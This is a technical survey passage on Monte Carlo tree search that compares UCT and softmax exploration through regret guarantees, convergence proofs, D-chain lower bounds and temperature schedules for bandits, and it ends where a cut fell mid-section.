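# Softmax (Boltzmann) exploration versus UCT in Monte Carlo tree search: regret guarantees and planning with learned models

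## How tree search chooses an action, and two ways to count its mistakes

Monte Carlo tree search is a family of algorithms that choose an action by simulating many possible futures from the current situation. The program keeps statistics on how the simulations end and spends more of its later simulations on the options that have done well so far. When its time runs out, it proposes an action. Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, attribute much of the interest in the method to its success in the board game Go. Go has many legal moves, and in 2012 nobody had a reliable formula for scoring an unfinished position. Tree search did not need one, because it only has to score the end of each simulated game.

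At each step of a simulation, tree search needs a rule for choosing which action to try next. UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* in 2006, takes the action with the highest sum of its average result and an uncertainty bonus that shrinks with visits. Softmax rules, also known as Boltzmann rules, draw an action at random, with probability proportional to exp(value / τ). When the temperature τ is near zero, the rule almost always takes the action that looks best, and when τ is high, it chooses all actions with nearly equal probability. Researchers have proved different results about UCT and softmax, often for different kinds of error, so comparing them first requires explaining what a search does and what counts as a mistake.

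### The decision problem

The usual setting is a finite-horizon Markov decision process, which has states, actions and a horizon H, the number of steps before the process ends. Taking action a in state s gives a reward R(s, a) and moves the agent to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the goal is to find the policy with the greatest expected total reward.

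Two functions describe how good things are under perfect play. V*(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards for an agent that acts optimally. Q*(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. Each defines the other:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′), summing over next states s′

V*(s) = max over a of Q*(s, a), and V*(s) = 0 when no steps remain

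The gap of an action is the expected return lost by taking it once and then playing perfectly: Δ(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a). The best action has gap zero.

In a two-step problem, an agent at the root goes left to state x or right to state y, with no reward yet. The two actions in x give rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the two in y give 0.9 and 0.1. Then V*(x) = 0.6 and V*(y) = 0.9, so right is the better first move and left has a gap of 0.3. If the agent moved at random in the second step, left would be better, since the average reward is 0.55 in x and only 0.5 in y.

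An agent could solve this by working backwards from the last step, but large problems have far too many states for that, so it plans only for its current state, acts, and plans again. Even then, an exhaustive lookahead is usually infeasible. Kocsis and Szepesvári motivate their method by noting that a planner that considered only half of the actions at every step, down to depth D, would cut its work by a factor of 2^D, or about a million at depth 20.

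To simulate, the planner needs a model, which in this literature means anything that takes a state and an action and returns a next state and a reward. *Variance Driven Exploration* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which each call returns a sampled next state and reward, and the next call continues from that state. The rules of chess or a physics simulator can serve as the model. The model does not have to give the probability of each outcome, since the search only draws samples from it.

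### One trial, step by step

A trial is one simulated path from the root to a new leaf, followed by an update of the nodes on the path. The program starts with a tree that contains only the root and repeats four steps until it has run its budget of n trials.

1. Select. Starting at the root, the program picks an action, asks the model for the next state, and goes on like this for as long as it stays inside the tree.
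2. Expand. When it reaches a state that is not in the tree, it adds that state as a new node.
3. Evaluate. It gives the new node a first value, classically by playing random actions to the horizon (a rollout) and adding up the rewards.
4. Back up. It walks back along the path. For each action it took inside the tree, it raises the visit count N by one and moves the estimate Q̂ towards the total reward G that followed: Q̂ ← Q̂ + (G − Q̂) / N.

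Here are four trials on the two-step problem. In the first two, the random rollout happens to hit the poorer action both times.

| Trial | Path | Total reward | Average for left | Average for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, add y, random move | 0.1 | none yet | 0.1 |
| 2 | left, add x, random move | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | left, then the 0.6 action in x | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 4 | right, then the 0.9 action in y | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

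After four trials the averages wrongly favour left, even though the search has already found the 0.9. The backup causes this error, which shows why it helps to separate three choices that descriptions of these algorithms often conflate.

The search policy picks actions inside the tree during a trial. UCT and softmax selection are both search policies. (Browne and colleagues call this the tree policy, and call the rule for rollouts the default policy.)

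The backup turns what the search found below a node into a value for that node. UCT averages over everything it tried, including poor choices. A maximum backup gives a state the value of its best action so far, which here means 0.9 for y and 0.6 for x, so the same four trials now favour right. Keller and Helmert (2013), in *Trial-Based Heuristic Tree Search for Finite Horizon MDPs*, point out that if one action at a good node has a very low reward, a single trial through it can distort the node's average for many trials afterwards. Their algorithm DP-UCT, which differs from UCT only in having a backup closer to the maximum, beat UCT on the benchmark problems of a 2011 planning competition. When rewards are noisy, though, a maximum backup can overestimate a state's value, because the largest of several estimates is often too high by chance.

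The recommendation is the action the program finally proposes at the root. It need not follow the search policy. Feldman and Domshlak (2012), in *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes*, remark that nobody properly specified this step for UCT. That is a little harsh, since the pseudocode of Kocsis and Szepesvári returns the action with the highest average reward, but it is fair to later practice, which varies. Some programs recommend the action they tried most often, others the one with the highest average plus bonus, and some draw at random.

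Comparisons between UCT and softmax search often change more than one of these at once. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) compares UCT with algorithms that draw actions from a softmax and also back up maxima instead of averages. If such an algorithm outperforms UCT, that result alone does not show that random selection was the reason.

### The bandit, and why a tree node is harder

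With a horizon of one step, the tree is a single node with K actions. This is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines. Each action i (an "arm") gives a random reward with an unknown mean μᵢ, the best mean is μ*, and the gap of arm i is μ* − μᵢ. The player learns about an arm only by pulling it, so each pull of the arm that currently looks best is one not used to test the others. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) splits the player's task into an allocation strategy, which decides which arm to pull in each round, and a recommendation strategy, which names one arm at the end. These are the search policy and the recommendation of a tree search, with no backup between them because there is nothing below the node.

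Kocsis and Szepesvári treat each node of the tree as a separate bandit whose payoffs are the total rewards of the paths that pass through it. In an ordinary bandit, an arm's payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but at an inner node of a tree they are neither independent nor identically distributed. Kocsis and Szepesvári describe these payoffs as drifting, because the search below the node keeps changing which actions it takes.

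The two-step problem shows this without any randomness in the problem itself. Suppose the third visit to y tries the 0.1 action again, now as a choice inside the tree, and every later visit takes the 0.9 action. The root's average payoff for right is then 0.37 after three visits, 0.74 after ten and 0.88 after a hundred, and it approaches 0.9. The average changes only because the search chooses differently at y; the payoffs there stay the same. Kocsis and Szepesvári write the mean of the first n payoffs of an action as μᵢ + δᵢ,ₙ, where the drift term δᵢ,ₙ must vanish as n grows. Here the drift is −0.53 after three visits, −0.16 after ten and −0.016 after a hundred. If the search dropped this action after three visits, it would be judging y by its own poor early choices there.

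Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, consider dependence the more severe problem. What the search does in y on its fiftieth visit depends on what it saw there on the previous forty-nine, so the payoffs that reach the root are not independent draws, but the standard inequalities for how fast an average converges assume that they are. The rewards meet the standard assumptions only at the lowest layer of the tree. In every higher layer, the payoffs come from bandit algorithms running in the layer below. Domshlak and Feldman (2013), in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, quote an early observation by the developers of the Go program MoGo that, in practice, the bias grows from the deep levels of the tree to the root.

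Search methods that don't use UCT or averages can face the same problem. The algorithms in *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) store a whole distribution of payoffs for each action. That distribution drifts as the subtree grows, so guarantees from the bandit literature do not carry over directly. *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025) instead redesigns the search to remove the drift. It keeps the mean payoff of each action fixed to fit the assumptions of sequential halving, a bandit algorithm that discards the worse half of the remaining actions in each round.

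### Two regrets

Suppose the search has run n trials, taking action aₜ at the root s₀ in trial t, and then recommends action â. Cumulative regret adds up the gaps of everything it tried:

Rₙ = Σ [V*(s₀) − Q*(s₀, aₜ)], summing over t = 1, …, n

Simple regret is the gap of the recommended action alone:

rₙ = V*(s₀) − Q*(s₀, â)

In a bandit, the same formulas hold with μ* in place of V* and the mean of the chosen arm in place of Q*. The program went left in two of the four trials in the table, with a gap of 0.3 each time, so its cumulative regret is 0.6. Its simple regret is 0.3 if it recommends by average and zero if it recommends by maximum.

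Which of the two measures matters depends on whether bad choices during the trials matter in themselves. Bubeck and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial for a severe disease, where every patient on the worse treatment is a real loss, so cumulative regret is the right measure. For a company testing face cream formulas, only the product it finally sells counts. Planning is much more like testing face creams, because the rewards in the simulations are "fictitious", as Feldman and Domshlak put it, and simulating a bad move takes about as much computer time as simulating a good one.

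An algorithm can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a planner has 1,000 trials to choose between two actions, which give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 and otherwise give 0. One planner tries each action 500 times and recommends the one with the higher average. Its cumulative regret is 500 × 0.1 = 50, and it recommends the wrong action about 0.07% of the time, for an expected simple regret of 0.00007. A second planner tries each action 50 times, gives the other 900 trials to whichever is ahead, and recommends that one. The wrong action is ahead about 16% of the time, so cumulative regret averages about 19, with 5 from the first 100 trials and 14 from the times the planner commits to the wrong action. Its expected simple regret is 0.016, more than two hundred times that of the first planner. The second planner would be better if each trial were a treatment given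 to a patient, but the first is better for simulations, where only the final recommendation matters. Bubeck and colleagues proved that this conflict is general, and that pushing cumulative regret down limits how fast simple regret can fall.

Some papers instead report the probability of recommending a suboptimal action. Expected simple regret is at most that probability times the largest gap, and at least that probability times the smallest nonzero gap. But the error probability doesn't reflect how much worse the recommended action is than the best one.

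Researchers use "simple regret" for slightly different quantities. Painter and colleagues define it as V*(s) − V^ψ(s), where ψ is the whole recommended policy and V^ψ its expected total reward. This includes losses from the recommendations in every state the agent would go on to visit, so it is never smaller than the loss from the first action alone, and a bound on it is the stronger result. Trinh and colleagues use the term for the expected shortfall of the search's value estimate at the root, which measures error in the estimate rather than the loss from the action the agent takes.

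An algorithm is consistent if its expected simple regret goes to zero as the budget grows:

E[rₙ] → 0 as n → ∞

Domshlak and Feldman call the same property soundness, because some tree searches converge, "but not necessarily to the right thing". Consistency is a weak requirement, since it doesn't limit how many trials the algorithm may need. Algorithms are compared mainly by how fast their error shrinks, and a polynomial rate (an error that shrinks like 1/n or 1/√n) is far slower in the long run than an exponential one (an error that shrinks like exp(−kn) for some constant k > 0).

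Nearly all of these guarantees assume the model is correct. The model that the search queries also defines Q*, and hence both regrets, so a consistent search in a faulty model is guaranteed only to find the best action in that model. An exception is *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026), which accounts for uncertainty about rewards and transitions during the search.

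## UCT: choosing by upper confidence bound, and what has been proved about it

With a correct model, the main question about UCT is how fast its errors shrink as the budget grows. The analysis starts from UCB1, the bandit algorithm that UCT runs at every tree node. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved a bound on UCB1's cumulative regret that holds for any number of pulls.

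### The bonus in a single bandit

The average of a few rewards can be far from the true mean, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this happens. Take s independent rewards between 0 and 1 with mean μ. The probability that their average X̄ exceeds μ by c or more is at most exp(−2sc²), and the same limit applies to falling short by c or more. UCB1 sets c so that this limit equals t⁻⁴, where t counts all pulls so far. Solving exp(−2sc²) = t⁻⁴ gives

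c = √(2 ln t / s)

After one pull of each arm, UCB1 always pulls the arm with the highest X̄ᵢ + √(2 ln t / sᵢ), where X̄ᵢ is arm i's average reward, sᵢ is the number of times it has been pulled, and t is the total number of pulls so far. The square-root term is a bonus that shrinks as an arm is pulled and grows slowly while other arms are pulled, so every arm is eventually pulled again.

UCB1 can pull a bad arm i, with gap Δᵢ, only if one of two things has happened. Either an average is misleading (the best arm's is more than its bonus too low, or arm i's is more than its bonus too high), or arm i has so few pulls that twice its bonus still exceeds the gap. Misleading averages cause at most π²/3 pulls in expectation, however long the game lasts. Twice the bonus drops to the gap once arm i has 8 ln n / Δᵢ² pulls. The expected number of pulls of arm i in n rounds is therefore at most

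8 ln n / Δᵢ² + 1 + π²/3

Each of these pulls adds Δᵢ to the regret, so the cumulative regret is at most the sum over the bad arms of 8 ln n / Δᵢ, plus a constant. The lecture notes *Bandit theory part I* (2016) give an even shorter proof of the same leading term in the number of pulls, for a player who knows the number of rounds in advance.

For two arms with means 0.6 and 0.5, the bound on regret after 1,000 pulls is about 553. This is useless, since always pulling the worse arm would lose only 100. After 100,000 pulls the bound is about 921, against a worst case of 10,000. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that some logarithmic growth is unavoidable, but the factor of 8 can be reduced. A more complicated rule in the same paper by Auer and colleagues brings it close to 1/2. In their experiments, a variant that adjusts the bonus to each arm's measured variance did substantially better than UCB1,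 although they could not prove a regret bound for it.

### UCB1 at every node, and PUCT

Kocsis and Szepesvári put a copy of UCB1 at each node of the tree. In state s, UCT takes the action with the highest value of

Q̂(s, a) + 2C √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Here N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search took action a in s. Setting C = 1/√2 gives the UCB1 bonus. Kocsis and Szepesvári allow a larger C at inner nodes to account for drift in the payoffs returned from deeper in the tree.

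In the two-step problem from earlier, left and right had two visits each after four trials, with averages of 0.55 and 0.5. Both bonuses are 1.18, so the fifth trial goes left. In x it tries the 0.5 action, which the search had not yet selected, and the average for left drops to 0.53. The bonus is now 1.04 for left and 1.27 for right, so the sixth trial goes right, although right still has the lower average.

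AlphaGo and its successors, including AlphaZero, use a different bonus, known as PUCT:

Q̂(s, a) + c_puct · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the prior policy, a neural network's guess of how good each action is before any search. An action with a prior of 0.01 gets a hundredth of the bonus it would get with a prior of 1, so the search may never try a move with a very low prior. Doubling an action's visits roughly halves its PUCT bonus, but cuts its UCT bonus by only 29%. PUCT does not come from Hoeffding's inequality, though later work justifies it as regularised optimisation.

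### The gap in the original proof

Kocsis and Szepesvári claimed that in a finite-horizon problem the average payoff at the root has a bias of O(ln n / n), and that the probability of recommending a wrong action falls polynomially to zero. Their proof works upwards from the leaves. At the lowest layer the payoffs are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. For the layer above, the proof requires a similar inequality for the average payoff from each lower node, since otherwise a logarithmic bonus does not give a valid upper confidence bound, but this inequality does not hold in general.

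Suppose a node has one action that gives reward 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and another that always gives 0.5. If the better action gives 0 on each of its first 8 ln n pulls, its bonus cannot raise its upper confidence bound above 0.5 within n visits, so UCB1 keeps choosing the other action. Such a streak has probability 0.4^(8 ln n), or about n^−7.3. The node's average reward over n visits is therefore at least 0.1 below its true value with at least roughly that probability, which is about 10⁻²⁹ for n = 10,000. For 10,000 independent rewards with mean 0.6, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of an average that low below 10⁻⁸⁶.

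Both events are too rare to observe, but the proof depends on the difference between their probabilities. After s visits to this node, the bonus its parent gives it equals 0.1 when t = e^(0.005s). At that point the proof requires the chance of a 0.1 error to be at most t⁻⁴ = e^(−0.02s), but the actual chance is about s^−7.3, which is far larger for large s.

Shah and colleagues trace the mistake to a lemma in the longer version of the 2006 paper, which requires a conditional independence that the payoffs do not have. They also doubt that anyone could prove the claim as stated. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári had shown in 2009 that even in an ordinary bandit, UCB's regret concentrates only polynomially around its mean. Mao, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *POLY-HOOT*, also call the assumption unrealistic.

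The problem mostly affects the rate of convergence. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) observes that the logarithm in the bonus keeps growing, so the search visits every node infinitely often, and concludes that UCT eventually converges. Mao and colleagues write that a logarithmic bonus does not guarantee even asymptotic convergence. For a finite tree, Coquelin and Munos seem to be right. Once the averages below a node have settled, a worse action there gets only about ln t of the first t visits, too few to affect the node's own average. The same reasoning then applies one layer up. This argument does not show how long the averages take to settle.

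### The repair: a polynomial bonus

Shah and colleagues keep the induction but require less of each layer. They assume that the average X̄ₙ of an action's first n payoffs satisfies

P(|nX̄ₙ − nμ| ≥ √n · z) ≤ β / z^ξ for every z ≥ 1

for some constants β and ξ. The error probability has to fall only as a power of z, not exponentially. To match, they use the bonus

β^(1/ξ) · t^(1/4) / √s

They then prove that if the payoffs of every action at a node satisfy the condition, the combined payoffs of the node satisfy it too, with a larger β and a smaller ξ. That lets the induction climb to the root, where the search's value estimate V̂ₙ(s) satisfies

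|E[V̂ₙ(s)] − V*(s)| ≤ γ^H ε₀ + O(1/√n)

H is the depth of the search tree, γ < 1 is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards, and ε₀ is the largest error in the search's leaf values. If the leaf values are exact, only the 1/√n term remains. The theorem assumes finitely many actions, bounded rewards, a single best action at each node, and deterministic transitions.

The table compares the three bonuses for actions with different numbers of visits at a node with 10,000 visits, with β^(1/ξ) and c_puct · P both set to 1.

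| Rule | Bonus | 10 visits | 100 visits | 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | √(2 ln t / s) | 1.36 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Polynomial UCT | t^(1/4) / √s | 3.16 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| PUCT | √t / (1 + s) | 9.09 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

With the polynomial bonus, a worse action gets on the order of √n visits instead of ln n, which is where the 1/√n comes from. At a million trials, 1/√n is 0.001, while the ln n / n of the original claim is about 0.00001.

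The bound on the value estimate also limits simple regret. Suppose the leaf values are exact and the program picks its recommended action at random, in proportion to the visit counts at the root. The expected loss from that action is then at most the shortfall of the average payoff below the optimal value, so it also shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. With this recommendation rule, the repaired UCT is therefore consistent.

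The constants, which depend on the tree's depth and its smallest gap, are much less favorable. With each layer up the tree, ξ becomes ξ/4 − 1, and the theorem requires it to exceed 8 at the top. It must therefore exceed 36 one layer down, 148 in the layer below that, and about 2.4 million in the bottom layer of a tree of depth ten. Bounded independent rewards satisfy the condition for any ξ, but only with a larger β. The multiplier β^(1/ξ) then grows roughly as √ξ, so it about doubles with each extra layer. With the required multiplier, a search ten steps deep would spread its trials almost evenly over the actions at any ordinary budget. Programs that use a polynomial bonus with a small constant play well, but this guarantee does not cover them.

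Shah and colleagues point out that AlphaGo Zero's PUCT bonus, √t / s, is qualitatively similar to theirs. Their theorem does not cover PUCT because it requires the exponent on the visit count s in the denominator to be at most 1/2, and in PUCT that exponent is 1.

### What later analyses added

Most later proofs reuse this induction and relax one assumption at a time. Mao and colleagues allow a continuous range of actions instead of a finite list. They use a bandit algorithm that repeatedly splits the range into smaller regions, and they prove convergence at a polynomial rate to within any chosen distance of the optimal value.

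Proofs for random transitions came later. Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann (2024), in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, cover them using a different backup, the power mean, which raises the action values to a power p, averages them weighted by visits, and takes the p-th root. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary average, and a very large p gives nearly the maximum. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, keep the ordinary average and split each step of the search into a choice by the bandit rule and a random draw of the next state. Because the draws are independent and have fixed probabilities, Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far the frequency of each next state is likely to be from its probability. The payoffs of an action then meet the condition that Shah and colleagues' argument requires.

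Cömer and colleagues say their theorem lets a user calculate exploration constants that guarantee the optimal answer in the limit, and then a budget that gives a near-optimal answer with a chosen probability. The user must first estimate the smallest gap between the best action and the runner-up. A lower bound on that gap is easier to get than the full set of gaps, which would make search unnecessary, but it is still hard to find in a large problem. In their experiment on FrozenLake, a 4 × 4 grid with slippery ice, the error and its spread over ten random seeds both fell as the number of trials grew. This is consistent with the theorem but does not test its constants.

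Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, build on both papers for an agent that cares about bad outcomes as well as the average. They minimise (1/β) ln E[exp(βz)] instead of the expected cost E[z], which gives high costs more weight. Here β now measures risk aversion. For costs between −R and R, their rate in the bandit at each node is O(exp(2βR) / √n), which becomes the rate of Shah and colleagues as β goes to zero. With R = 1 and β = 2, the factor exp(2βR) is already about 55.

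Other work from 2026 extends polynomial guarantees to more problems. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) proves convergence for a search that uses the t^(1/4) / √s bonus and merges different paths to the same state. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) combines random transitions with continuous actions, and its error falls as n^(−ζ) for some ζ below 1/2. The proof in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* uses the bandit theorem of Dam and colleagues for its power mean. These results do not show how many trials a search needs before the guarantee is meaningful, and the lower bounds are more informative about that.

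### The D-chain

Coquelin and Munos designed a deterministic problem, the D-chain, to make UCT fail. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected their proofs and extended them to the AlphaZero rule. The chain has D steps, and at each one the agent can continue or stop. Stopping after d steps gives a reward of 1 − (d + 1)/D, and continuing to the end gives 1. With D = 4, stopping immediately gives 0.75, and stopping after one, two or three steps gives 0.5, 0.25 or 0.

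Call m(d) the number of trials that have passed through the node d steps along the chain, up to the moment just before UCT first reaches the end. On the trial that reaches the end, UCT prefers "continue" at every node. At the node d − 1 steps along, stopping has an average of exactly 1 − d/D. Continuing has an average of at most 1 − (d + 1)/D, since the search has not yet seen the 1. The bonus for continuing must therefore make up a difference of at least 1/D:

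√(2 ln m(d−1) / m(d)) ≥ 1/D

Squaring and rearranging gives the recurrence

m(d−1) ≥ exp(m(d) / 2D²)

If a node needs m(d) visits, the node above it needs a number exponential in m(d), and this growth repeats at each level up the tree. The exponential bound is only useful once m(d) is well above 2D², because for smaller counts it requires at most e visits to the node above. The original proof missed this when the rewards lie between 0 and 1. Orseau and Munos repair it by noting that the stopping action must have at least as many visits as the continuing action, so the counts at least double from each node to the one above it until they are large enough for the exponential bound to apply.

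For D = 16, if the bonus for stopping is also kept, the inequality forces these minimum visit counts, from the last node of the chain upwards: 1, 3, 7, 16, 36, 84, 208, 581, about 2,100, about 19,000. The minimum then jumps to about 10¹⁶ visits for the next node, and five more nodes lie above that one. Orseau and Munos give e^(e^25) as a lower bound on the number of trials for D = 16. A complete binary tree of that depth has only 65,536 leaves, and the chain itself has 17 possible endings.

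A polynomial bonus reduces the number of trials needed, but the number is still impractical. With t^(1/4) / √s the recurrence becomes m(d−1) ≥ (m(d) / D²)², so the counts square at each level instead of exponentiating. Orseau and Munos give a lower bound of 2^1024 trials for D = 25. For the AlphaZero rule with equal priors on both actions and c = c_puct · P, they get m(d−1) ≥ (m(d) / cD)² and a lower bound of 2^2048 trials for D = 20 and c = 2. These bounds are consistent with the 1/√n rate of Shah and colleagues, whose bonus has a much larger multiplier and whose O(·) allows an arbitrarily large constant.

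### How much the worst case shows

The D-chain is deterministic, and UCT wastes nearly all of its trials returning to endings whose exact reward it already knows. Orseau and Munos note that the lower bound would not apply to a program that never visited a finished ending twice. On the chain, such a program would need at most D + 1 trials that reach an ending. *The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) uses a softer version of this fix. It tracks how much of the tree below each action remains unexplored, from 1 for all of it to 0 for none, and multiplies the bonus by that number. On chains of length 25, 50 and 100, where every wrong step ends the episode with 0 and only the last step gives a reward of 1, standard tree search learned nothing, while the modified search learned on all three. On ordinary test problems such as CartPole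 and two Atari games, it did as well as the standard method or better, mostly at small budgets.

This fix is limited when rewards are random, because one visit to an ending does not reveal its average reward. Orseau and Munos also describe a version of the problem on an infinite tree, which has no endings to eliminate.

The bound for the AlphaZero rule also assumes a prior of 1/2 on both actions everywhere, as if the network had learned nothing. A prior that strongly favoured continuing would send the search down the chain quickly, while one that favoured stopping would slow it further, since a smaller c strengthens the recurrence. The result therefore applies to PUCT when its network is uninformative, which is most likely in positions unlike those it was trained on.

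Until UCT finds the end of the chain, it recommends stopping at once, which gives a reward of 1 − 1/D instead of 1. For D = 16 the simple regret is 0.0625, and it stays there for longer than any computer will run. This loss is small only because of how the rewards are scaled. Halving every reward for stopping raises the loss at the root to more than half the reward range and only changes 2D² to 8D² in the recurrence. The delay would still be impractically long in a somewhat longer chain.

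The chain is so hard because each step along the best path looks worse than the one before, right up to the last. Real problems contain weaker versions of this. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, examined 50 grandmaster chess games and found that 52% had at least one "soft trap", a position where a shallow search and a deep one disagreed sharply about the value of the best move. On artificial game trees, they found that UCT's convergence time grows exponentially with the depth of the critical choices. In chess, UCT with 50,000 trials and a good evaluation function was only about as strong as an exhaustive search two moves deep with the same function. But when neither side had chess knowledge, UCT scored 96% against an exhaustive search six moves deep.

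UCT does well when good actions tend to lead to good outcomes even under poor play, because those actions then tend to have higher averages early on. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested it on random game trees with this property, where each move has a hidden number and the sum along the path decides the winner. A strong move therefore improves every outcome below it. With B moves per turn and D turns, UCT needed on the order of B^(D/2) trials, about as many positions as alpha-beta examines. For B = 2 and D = 20, that is about a thousand trials in a tree with a million leaves. These tests used a bonus that shrinks with depth, which is not the one in their theorem. Coquelin and Munos describe the same strength in terms of depth. If everything below some depth d has the same value, UCT's regret is that of a tree of depth d, even though d is not an input to the algorithm.

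Removing the worst case loses much of this advantage. Coquelin and Munos propose a Modified UCT whose bonus is large enough to give a true upper bound at every node. This requires the bonus near the root to grow by a factor of about 2.4 for each extra level of depth. For a tree of depth D, the regret is then of order 2.4^D √n up to a logarithmic factor, which for moderate D is far smaller than a tower of exponentials. But if one half of the tree contained only zeros and the other half only ones, Modified UCT would still choose the two halves almost equally often for a number of trials exponential in D, while ordinary UCT would favour the half with ones almost at once.

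## Softmax selection in a single decision: why the temperature is hard to set

Softmax selection has no uncertainty bonus like the one in UCB1. In a bandit, it pulls arm i with probability

pᵢ = exp(X̄ᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(X̄ⱼ / τ), summing over all arms j

where X̄ᵢ is again the average reward of arm i so far. Reinforcement learning has used this rule for decades, but when Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, looked for theory behind it, they found almost none, even for the ordinary bandit. Their own results concern cumulative regret in that setting.

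### What the temperature does

Softmax's action probabilities depend only on the differences between the actions' average rewards, divided by τ. Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing, but multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing τ by ten. A temperature that suits one problem can therefore be useless on another with differently scaled rewards.

The table assumes that the averages already equal the true means and that every worse arm has a gap of 0.1.

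| τ | Two arms: share of pulls on the worse arm | One best arm and 99 worse ones: share of pulls on the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 11.9% | 6.9% |
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 99.6% |

At τ = 0.02, softmax nearly always pulls the better of two arms, but with a hundred arms it pulls a suboptimal one 40% of the time, because the small probabilities of pulling each one add up.

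Suppose there are two arms whose mean rewards differ by 0.1, and τ stays at 0.1. Softmax keeps sampling both arms, so its averages become accurate. Even then, it gives 27% of its pulls to the worse arm, so its regret grows linearly, by about 0.027 per pull. The UCB1 bound for this gap is about 80 ln n, which exceeds the softmax regret until about 31,000 pulls. After a million pulls, the regret is about 26,900 for softmax and at most about 1,106 for UCB1.

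### Cooling too slowly, and cooling too fast

The obvious fix is to lower the temperature as the averages improve. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues first work out how fast it must fall. They take two arms with gap Δ and assume that the player already knows both means exactly, so that all the regret comes from the randomness of the rule. At time t, the probability of pulling the worse arm is then at least exp(−Δ/τ) / 2. With the temperature

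τₜ = Δ / ln(tΔ²)

this probability is of order 1/(tΔ²), and summing it over n pulls gives a regret of order ln n / Δ, the same as for UCB1. If the inverse temperature 1/τ grows at a slower rate than ln(tΔ²)/Δ, the regret grows faster than ln n / Δ (their Proposition 1). For Δ = 0.1, the temperature has to be down to about 0.022 after 10,000 pulls and 0.011 after a million.

But a schedule that cools this fast from the start can lock onto the wrong arm. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that if the temperature is below 1/(2 ln t) at every step, there is a problem with two arms on which regret is linear (their Theorem 1). In their example, arm 2 always gives 0.5, and arm 1 gives 1 with probability 0.5 + Δ and 0 otherwise. Arm 1 is better, but with some fixed probability its first few pulls all give 0. Its average is then 0, and the rule pulls it again at time t with probability

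1 / (1 + exp(0.5/τₜ))

With τₜ = 1/(3 ln t), for example, this probability is 1/(1 + t^1.5). The sum of these probabilities over all future times is finite, so there is a positive chance that the rule never pulls arm 1 again. In that case, the average of arm 1 stays at 0, because only another pull could correct it.

For Δ = 0.1, suppose the player tries each arm once and then follows this schedule. Arm 1 gives 0 on its first pull with probability 0.4. If it does, the probability that the player never pulls it again is 0.29. At least 12% of runs therefore lose 0.1 on every later pull.

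The two results limit what schedules of the form τₜ = 1/(c ln t) can achieve. If c is greater than 1, some problem has linear regret, by the same argument with an arm that always gives a reward close to 1. If c is at most 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rule pulls every arm infinitely often, so the averages converge, but it keeps pulling the worse arm with a probability of about t^(−cΔ). Regret is then of order n^(1−cΔ). With c = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the rule still pulls the worse arm 20% of the time after a million pulls, and total regret is about 21,800. Regret of order ln n at this gap would require c = 10.

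The same exponent appears in a harder setting, Q-learning, which updates its action values from real steps in an environment, with no model and no bonus. Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) gave the first regret bound for Q-learning with softmax exploration in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*. With temperature 1/(c ln t), one term of their bound is N^(1−c·gap/2) after N steps. The proof also needs a small c, at most 0.0125 for rewards up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, so a gap of 0.1 gives N^0.9994, which is practically linear. They then modified the rule to choose an action uniformly at random with a slowly shrinking probability, which brings the bound close to N^0.9 for any gap.

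### Exploring first and cooling later

Theorem 1 applies only when the temperature is low from the start. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues therefore also analyse a schedule with two phases for K arms with rewards between 0 and 1. For the first 16eK ln n / Δ² pulls the temperature is 1, so every arm has a probability of at least 1/(eK) at each step and collects enough samples for a reliable average. After that the temperature is Δ / ln(tΔ²), the rate from Proposition 1. They bound the regret by

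16eK ln n / Δ² + 9K / Δ²

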